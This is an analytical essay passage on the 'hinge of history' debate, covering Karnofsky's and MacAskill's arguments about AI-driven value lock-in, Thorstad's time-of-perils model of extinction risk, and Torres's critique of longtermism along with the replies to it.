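Another of his arguments is less convincing. Somebody presumably lives in the most important century, he says, so we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead those people to deny it. But a way of reasoning that fails only in that century is still very reliable overall.

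### What Karnofsky means by "most important"

Cold Takes distinguishes two meanings. In the weaker one, this century is the last chance for humans as we know them to shape whatever comes after them. In the stronger one, events this century fix the values of civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. Both describe how much is at stake, but influentialness in MacAskill's sense also depends on whether people know what to do, so a century could have enormous stakes and still not be very influential. Karnofsky says that many of the things we could do might make matters better or worse, and that it is hard to tell which. He ends with a call to vigilance rather than a call to action. MacAskill could accept all this and still say that the century is pivotal but not very influential.

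Karnofsky also imagines digital people, conscious minds running on computers, who say in 2080 that theirs is the most important decade. Their more advanced successors might say the same of a single day, and he thinks everyone could be right. A donor who agreed would still have to decide whether to spend now or save for 2080.

### Could anyone lock in their values for ever?

The stronger meaning depends on lock-in, which Karnofsky considers one of the two weakest points of the series. In *Weak point in “most important century”* he asks why no emperor or dictator has achieved it. He answers that rulers die and their successors want different things, and that new generations replace old ones. Governments also cannot watch everybody, and droughts or shortages disrupt their plans. He adds that many governments want to keep improving things.

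Advanced technology could remove most of these obstacles. Digital people and AI systems need not age, and whoever controlled the computers they ran on could monitor everything they did. Software can also keep many copies of itself and restore any copy that changes. MacAskill later made the same argument to 80,000 Hours. Institutions meant to be permanent have decayed in the past, he said, but AI that enforced a constitution and corrected its own errors could reduce the rate of decay to essentially zero.

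Competition is harder to remove, since even a stable society can be attacked by its neighbours. Karnofsky suggests three ways competition might end: the first country to develop PASTA could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. If competition continues, the future may still be predictable, with the most productive and aggressive beings taking over most of the galaxy. People might also deliberately keep the future open. Karnofsky argues that this century is the most important one if it decides between these outcomes, even if the result is an open future.

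He thinks most of the spirit of his argument survives without any lock-in, because humans would still have their last chance to shape the transition. For a longtermist, this overstates how much survives. If later events erase the transition's effects within a few thousand years, it matters very little to the distant future, even though it matters a great deal to those who live through it.

MacAskill made lock-in a central concern of *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism. He described three ways people might use AI to achieve it: building systems that share their goals, writing a fixed goal into a system, or uploading their own minds. That August, he told 80,000 Hours that AI might bring the equivalent of thousands of years of technological progress within our lifetimes. In the book, he wrote that values adopted "in the next few centuries" might shape the whole future. This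 is Parfit's claim, and one can accept it while doubting that people alive now are among the most influential ever. Elsewhere in the book, he made the stronger claim that events this century might well determine which values govern the future.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review from the same month, Hanson objected that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor control of the world. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values change, and programmers constantly alter software that could in principle last for ever. Lock-in would need one power to take over everywhere. Hanson thinks only a sudden leap in a single AI's intelligence could make that possible, and he finds such a leap unlikely. Even if one power did take over, he expects Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

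Hanson also thinks MacAskill's remedy is dangerous. MacAskill proposes a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity debates its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that an authority strong enough to hold back competition for that long could impose a lock-in of its own.

The example of software is weak evidence, because programmers change software when somebody wants it changed, and a ruler seeking lock-in would not want change. The objection about takeover is more serious. Error correction can preserve an AI's goals but cannot defeat its rivals, so lock-in still requires somebody to win or the rivals to reach a lasting agreement. MacAskill returned to the subject in *Persistent Path Dependence*, one of the *Better Futures* essays that Forethought published in 2025. He argued that institutions enforced by AI, together with the first settlement of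 other star systems, could make decisions from our lifetimes last indefinitely.

### MacAskill's change of mind

By then he had largely given up his earlier scepticism. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, considers what would happen if AI produced at least a century's worth of technological progress in a decade while human institutions did not speed up to match. MacAskill asked listeners of 80,000 Hours to imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with so little time the government would probably have acted much more aggressively.

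In the same interview, recorded in February 2025, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill about his 2019 article on the hinge of history, which MacAskill misdated to 2017. MacAskill explained why he had changed his mind by contrasting the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases, with the inside view, which reasons from how this particular case works. The outside view had implied that we were very unlikely to live at a crucial moment and that technology would keep advancing at its usual pace. Since then he had been informally checking which approach predicted events better, and he thought the inside view had.

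His first example was COVID. In January and February 2020, anyone who took the exponential growth of infections seriously could see that the world was about to change dramatically. He also credited inside-view reasoners with good predictions about when a vaccine would arrive, how solar power would grow and how AI would progress. Some had bet their own money on their forecasts and done far better than the market.

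This is useful evidence, but MacAskill said he wished he had collected it more systematically, since it is easy to remember the successes of people you know and forget their failures. He also acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, did not share many of his new views. The successes he listed were forecasts of trends over months or years. They are a reason to listen to the same people about when AI will reach a certain level, but much weaker evidence that anyone can foresee its effects over millions of years.

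The evidence about AI had also improved. In the 2020 paper, MacAskill complained that the informal arguments that we live at the hinge of history generally lacked data or extrapolation from trends. By 2025 he could point to measured trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and to models that did well on tests of machine-learning research, the skill AI would need to speed up its own development.

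In March 2025, METR estimated that the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around an hour, and that the length of tasks models could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. Models have kept improving since. This progress supports Karnofsky's premise that AI can automate research, but it provides little evidence about whether lock-in would follow.

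MacAskill's last reason was that AI is growing from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, through a surge of investment that can happen only once. If spending on AI starts at 0.1 percent of world output and doubles every year relative to the economy, it passes 10 percent within seven years, and its growth has to slow soon afterwards. The next five to ten years should therefore bring an unusually large amount of progress towards human-level AI. This is the growth argument on a much shorter timescale, and it weakens his own reply to that argument, which was that economic growth made only a period of a few millennia unusual, not a single decade. But if the surge ends before AI reaches human level, progress will probably slow, and the decisive period may be much later.

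### Which of the 2019 arguments does this answer?

MacAskill's new reasons mostly concern how far we can trust the evidence. He had called the hinge claim "fishy" partly because nobody had shown that they could reason reliably about such things. A good forecasting record helps to answer that objection, but it doesn't change the prior. Someone who still started from 1 in 100 million could not get close to 10 percent on a record of predicting pandemics and solar panels. His change of mind makes sense if he now accepts a much higher prior, such as Karnofsky's 1 in 1,000, or if he is making a weaker claim. 80,000 Hours summarised his new position as the belief that we are entering "one of the most critical periods for humanity ever", which could be true even if none of us is among the million most influential people out of a trillion trillion.

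MacAskill's inductive argument, that later people will know more and so can use resources better, still partly holds. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, people with AI advisers may understand far more within a few years than we do now, which strengthens the case for leaving decisions to them. MacAskill accepts this for many of the problems an intelligence explosion would bring, which he thinks we can hand to a superintelligent AI once we have one that shares our aims.

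Other problems cannot wait, because early choices determine who will make the later ones and what they will care about. A dictator who seized power with the help of AI would have no reason to give it up if someone later discovered a better moral theory. MacAskill makes a similar point about the legal status of AI systems, which may deserve moral consideration. He says that people could easily find out how farm animals suffer, but most choose not to. If the law treats AI systems purely as software from the start, it will give power to people who do not care about the systems' interests, and better knowledge may come too late to change that.

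His more recent proposals also call for urgent action while trying to leave the largest questions open. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, reports MacAskill's view that a handful of people inside AI companies are setting the dispositions of systems that already advise millions, and that their choices may influence the character of superintelligence. If he is right, these people are highly influential in his original sense, provided they know enough to choose well.

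Yet he opposes aiming for any particular utopia, since locking in today's best guesses could preserve mistakes we can't yet see. He would rather reach what he calls "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards a good future. He wants power widely distributed on the way there, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views. If governments are going to build superintelligence, he thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one country, because its members are unlikely to all become authoritarian. Hanson's worry about central power applies to such a coalition too, though less than to a single government.

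## What do Thorstad and Torres object to in claims that the present is pivotal?

The danger of extinction is the most common reason for thinking that the present is pivotal. David Thorstad, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and its published successor, *High risk, low reward* (2023), that this danger makes the present pivotal only if the danger will end soon, and he doubts that it will. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, objects on moral grounds, worrying about what people will neglect, or feel entitled to do, if they think the whole future depends on them.

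### Thorstad's model

Thorstad starts with a model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)^2 + *v*(1 − *r*)^3 + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The entire future is worth only 4*v* if the risk is 20 percent per century, which is Thorstad's example of a pessimistic estimate, and 999*v* if the risk is 0.1 percent.

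Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the future after it, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, and the level of risk cancels out. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also shortens the future they would be saving. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent.

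In this model, no century is more influential than another, because a donor in any later century would face the same choice with the same gain. The gains can also be small. Reducing this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of the value of a century, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

He then tries to make the gain larger without assuming that the danger will end. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth this century is worth 4.5*v*. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, the same cut is worth 60.5*v*. But under cubic growth, cutting the risk by a tenth would be worth about 75 million *v* if the risk were only 0.2 percent, so pessimism about the risk makes reducing it much less valuable. If every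 century has the same value and the risk starts at 20 percent, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would gain only five-ninths of *v*.

The result is very different if risk falls to 0.01 percent per century after this one. The future beyond this century is then worth about 10,000*v*, and cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent raises the chance of reaching it by two percentage points, for a gain of about 200*v*. But if the high risk lasts 21 centuries, humanity would have to survive another 20 of them at 20 percent each, which has about a 1 percent chance (0.8^20), and the gain drops to about 2.4*v*.

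Thorstad's formula gives these gains from the same cut under other assumptions:

| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 21 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2*v* | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 20*v* | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.3*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 2.4*v* |

Thorstad compares this to having a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger will end after the weekend, you should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If it will last all year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time you have.

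The model also affects whether donors should save their money to give later. If the peril lasts 21 centuries, the cut in risk that is worth 2.4*v* today would be worth 200*v* in the last century, so by MacAskill's measure people then would be far more influential than we are. But money saved for them has only about a 1 percent chance of reaching anyone, which cancels almost all of that advantage. Whether to save would then depend on investment returns and on how cheaply later people could reduce the risk.

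Thorstad concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is not well supported, but a donor doesn't need to be confident of it. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that risk falls to 0.01 percent after this century, and a 95 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. Cutting today's risk by a tenth would be worth about 10*v*. It would be worth less than *v* only if the chance of a quick fall were below half a percent. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post about a related argument of his, similarly argues that the enormous value disappears only if we are almost certain that risk will never fall to nearly zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another critique, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low probability of surviving for a billion years.

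This is a good reply on behalf of donors, who can act on a 5 percent chance, but it does not show that we probably live at the hinge of history. To show that, we would need reasons to expect risk to fall soon.

### Why would the danger end?

Pessimists think extinction risk is high because new technology has given people the power to destroy themselves. Technology will keep advancing, so the natural forecast is that risk will rise. Anyone who expects it to fall from 20 percent to 0.01 percent has to explain a 2,000-fold drop.

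Parfit argued that settling space would make humanity safer. Thorstad agrees that it would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000 and the total existential risk at one in six, so eliminating natural risks would remove less than a thousandth of the total. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth. He also thinks that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably get it to another planet. Settlements light years apart might have years to prepare for a disaster that began elsewhere, but he doesn't expect such settlements for many millennia.

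The timetable for reaching other stars could be much shorter if AI brings thousands of years of technological progress within our lifetimes, as MacAskill thinks it might. But people would still have little protection against a hostile AI that could travel just as fast. Some writers, including Torres, have also argued that settling space would increase the risk of extinction, for example by contributing to wars.

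Sagan and Ord hope that wisdom will reduce the risk. Ord describes humanity as a young agent that may acquire virtues such as patience and unity as it grows up. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this would happen soon or how it would reduce the risk by so much. Unity, for example, could help because a government that cares only about its own citizens will do too little to prevent extinction. Most of the people who would benefit live elsewhere. But uniting the world would multiply the number of people a government answers to by only 20 for a country with 5 percent of the world's population, and by less for China and India, which each have more than 15 percent.

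This calculation probably understates what unity could achieve, since a united world would also have no rival states racing to build weapons or AI. His point about patience is harder to answer. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make governments somewhat more patient, but voters may well reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

The economic argument comes from a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Some economists think pollution follows this pattern, rising as countries industrialise and falling once they are rich. In Aschenbrenner's model, the economy produces consumer goods, which raise existential risk, and safety, which lowers it. If society divides its resources optimally between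 the two, and consumption does not raise risk much faster than safety lowers it, risk may grow for several centuries but eventually falls exponentially towards zero.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. He replies that the worst dangers come from advancing technology, not from consumption, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous. A system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it, which is why Ord thinks we should not develop one. Society is also unlikely to divide its resources optimally, because each country would rather let others pay for safety. Richer societies may still buy much more safety, but these objections make it hard to count on a 2,000-fold fall in risk. Even if the model is right, risk would rise for several centuries, making the present less pivotal than if the peril ended with this century.

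A superintelligent AI might manage all the other dangers, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single power, as Bostrom suggested. Thorstad says least about this explanation, though it matters most in the recent debate. *High risk, low reward* sets it aside in a footnote, on the grounds that it raises too many questions for one paper. Thorstad's critique therefore damages Parfit's argument from space settlement much more than the recent case from AI. Protective AI does face Hanson's difficulty about lock-in, since either one power has to win or rival powers have to reach a lasting agreement. But if either happened this century, the peril would be short and later risk very low, which are the two conditions under which Thorstad's own model makes the present pivotal.

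### Torres on salvation and violence

Torres finds longtermism religious partly because of its hope that AI will rescue humanity. In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres calls it a secular religion built on the worship of "future value". Torres writes that many longtermists seem convinced that a friendly superintelligence would begin an age of unprecedented safety and flourishing, and compares this to the Rapture, in which some Christians expect Jesus to carry believers up to heaven. One example is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded research on existential risk. Tallinn speculated that superintelligence would become an existential risk within 10 or 50 years, and said that getting AI right would make the other risks much more manageable.

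The comparison touches on the belief that we live at a decisive time, but the essay is mainly about how longtermists value the future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill calculated that if 100 trillion people are still to come, reducing the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives (10^14 × 10^−8 = 10^6). Torres imagines them in front of two buttons, one for each option, and finds it appalling that they would have to flip a coin to choose. Thorstad would question the 100 trillion, because humanity is very unlikely to last long enough for that many people to live unless risk falls. Torres would reject the trade even if the number were certain.

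In Current Affairs, Torres accuses longtermism of flattering the rich. Torres argues that the doctrine is popular with them because it gives them an excuse not to worry much about poverty and climate change, and implies that they are morally better for concentrating on extinction. Torres does not claim there that people believe they live at a decisive time because the belief makes them feel important.

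The belief that the present is pivotal matters more to Torres's fear of violence. In Inverse's *The Future of Earth*, Torres imagines a true believer who thinks an existential catastrophe is about to happen and is willing to use violence, perhaps even genocide, to prevent it. Besides believing that the future is enormously valuable, this person would have to think that the catastrophe was close and that their own actions could stop it. That is much like believing that they live at the hinge of history.

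Torres does not think the fear is exaggerated, because people have reasoned this way before. Torres mentioned to Farsight, a magazine about the future, Hitler's promise of a thousand-year Reich, which drew on Christian ideas about the end of the world. Another example was the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, in which a utopian and apocalyptic movement fought the ruling dynasty and more than 30 million people died.

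Yet Torres also thinks humanity is in great danger. In another 2021 essay, published in Aeon, Torres called for slowing or completely halting innovation. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* in the magazine Asterisk, quotes Torres as writing there that if technology keeps advancing at its current rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres therefore disputes what longtermists value and what they infer from the danger more than the danger itself. Brennan thinks the disagreement about priorities is simply factual, because someone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

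### The replies to Torres

Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* accuses Torres of quoting selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four, but omits the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a collapse from which civilisation could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next line, where Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should simply regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. These omissions matter because Torres relies heavily on such quotations to argue that longtermists might tolerate atrocities.

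On violence, Balwit argues that longtermists are unusually careful not to cause harm. They have also written often about the danger of basing decisions on tiny chances of huge benefits, and many of them, including Balwit and Bostrom, are not utilitarians. The appeal to longtermists' character looks weaker since Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, committed an enormous fraud, although Brennan says that the movement universally condemned it. The other points show that longtermism does not require anyone to commit atrocities, but they don't rule out that a frightened believer would commit them.

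Brennan finds little evidence that anybody has acted on the thought experiments that alarm Torres. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument past a certain point even if they cannot say exactly what is wrong with it. Brennan defends this by arguing that human reason is fallible, so someone who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. MacAskill used the same kind of reasoning about the hinge of history. This reasoning may be the best protection against the believer Torres imagines, because it implies that believers should become more suspicious of their theory as it demands more drastic acts.

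A more realistic test is Yudkowsky's support for an international treaty that would allow military strikes on countries developing advanced AI, even if they had nuclear weapons. Torres criticises him for accepting a risk of nuclear war. Brennan answers that policymakers have made such calculations since 1945, and that the moratorium on AI research Torres supports would also need some threat of force behind it. Yudkowsky's reasoning is therefore less unusual than Torres suggests, though it is still just as dangerous if he is wrong about AI.

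### Does it matter why people believe it?

In his 2019 post, MacAskill raised a related worry from inside the movement, that longtermists like him have a motive to overstate the risk. Neither this motive nor a resemblance to religion makes the claim false, but they do affect how strongly thoughtful people's belief in it counts as evidence. Suppose that 90 percent of thoughtful people would think their century decisive if it were, and 30 percent would think so if it weren't. Their belief then has a Bayes factor of 3, which hardly changes a small prior. If only 1 percent would believe it falsely, the factor would be 90. The long history of movements that expected the end of the world suggests that false belief is fairly common.

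This is a reason to discount people's judgement, but not evidence that anyone can check, such as the number of nuclear weapons or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. We should therefore doubt Karnofsky's even odds about what would follow the automation of science more than the evidence that AI is improving. Torres also expects a catastrophe if technology continues on its present course, and so cannot use the comparison with religion to dismiss that expectation in others.
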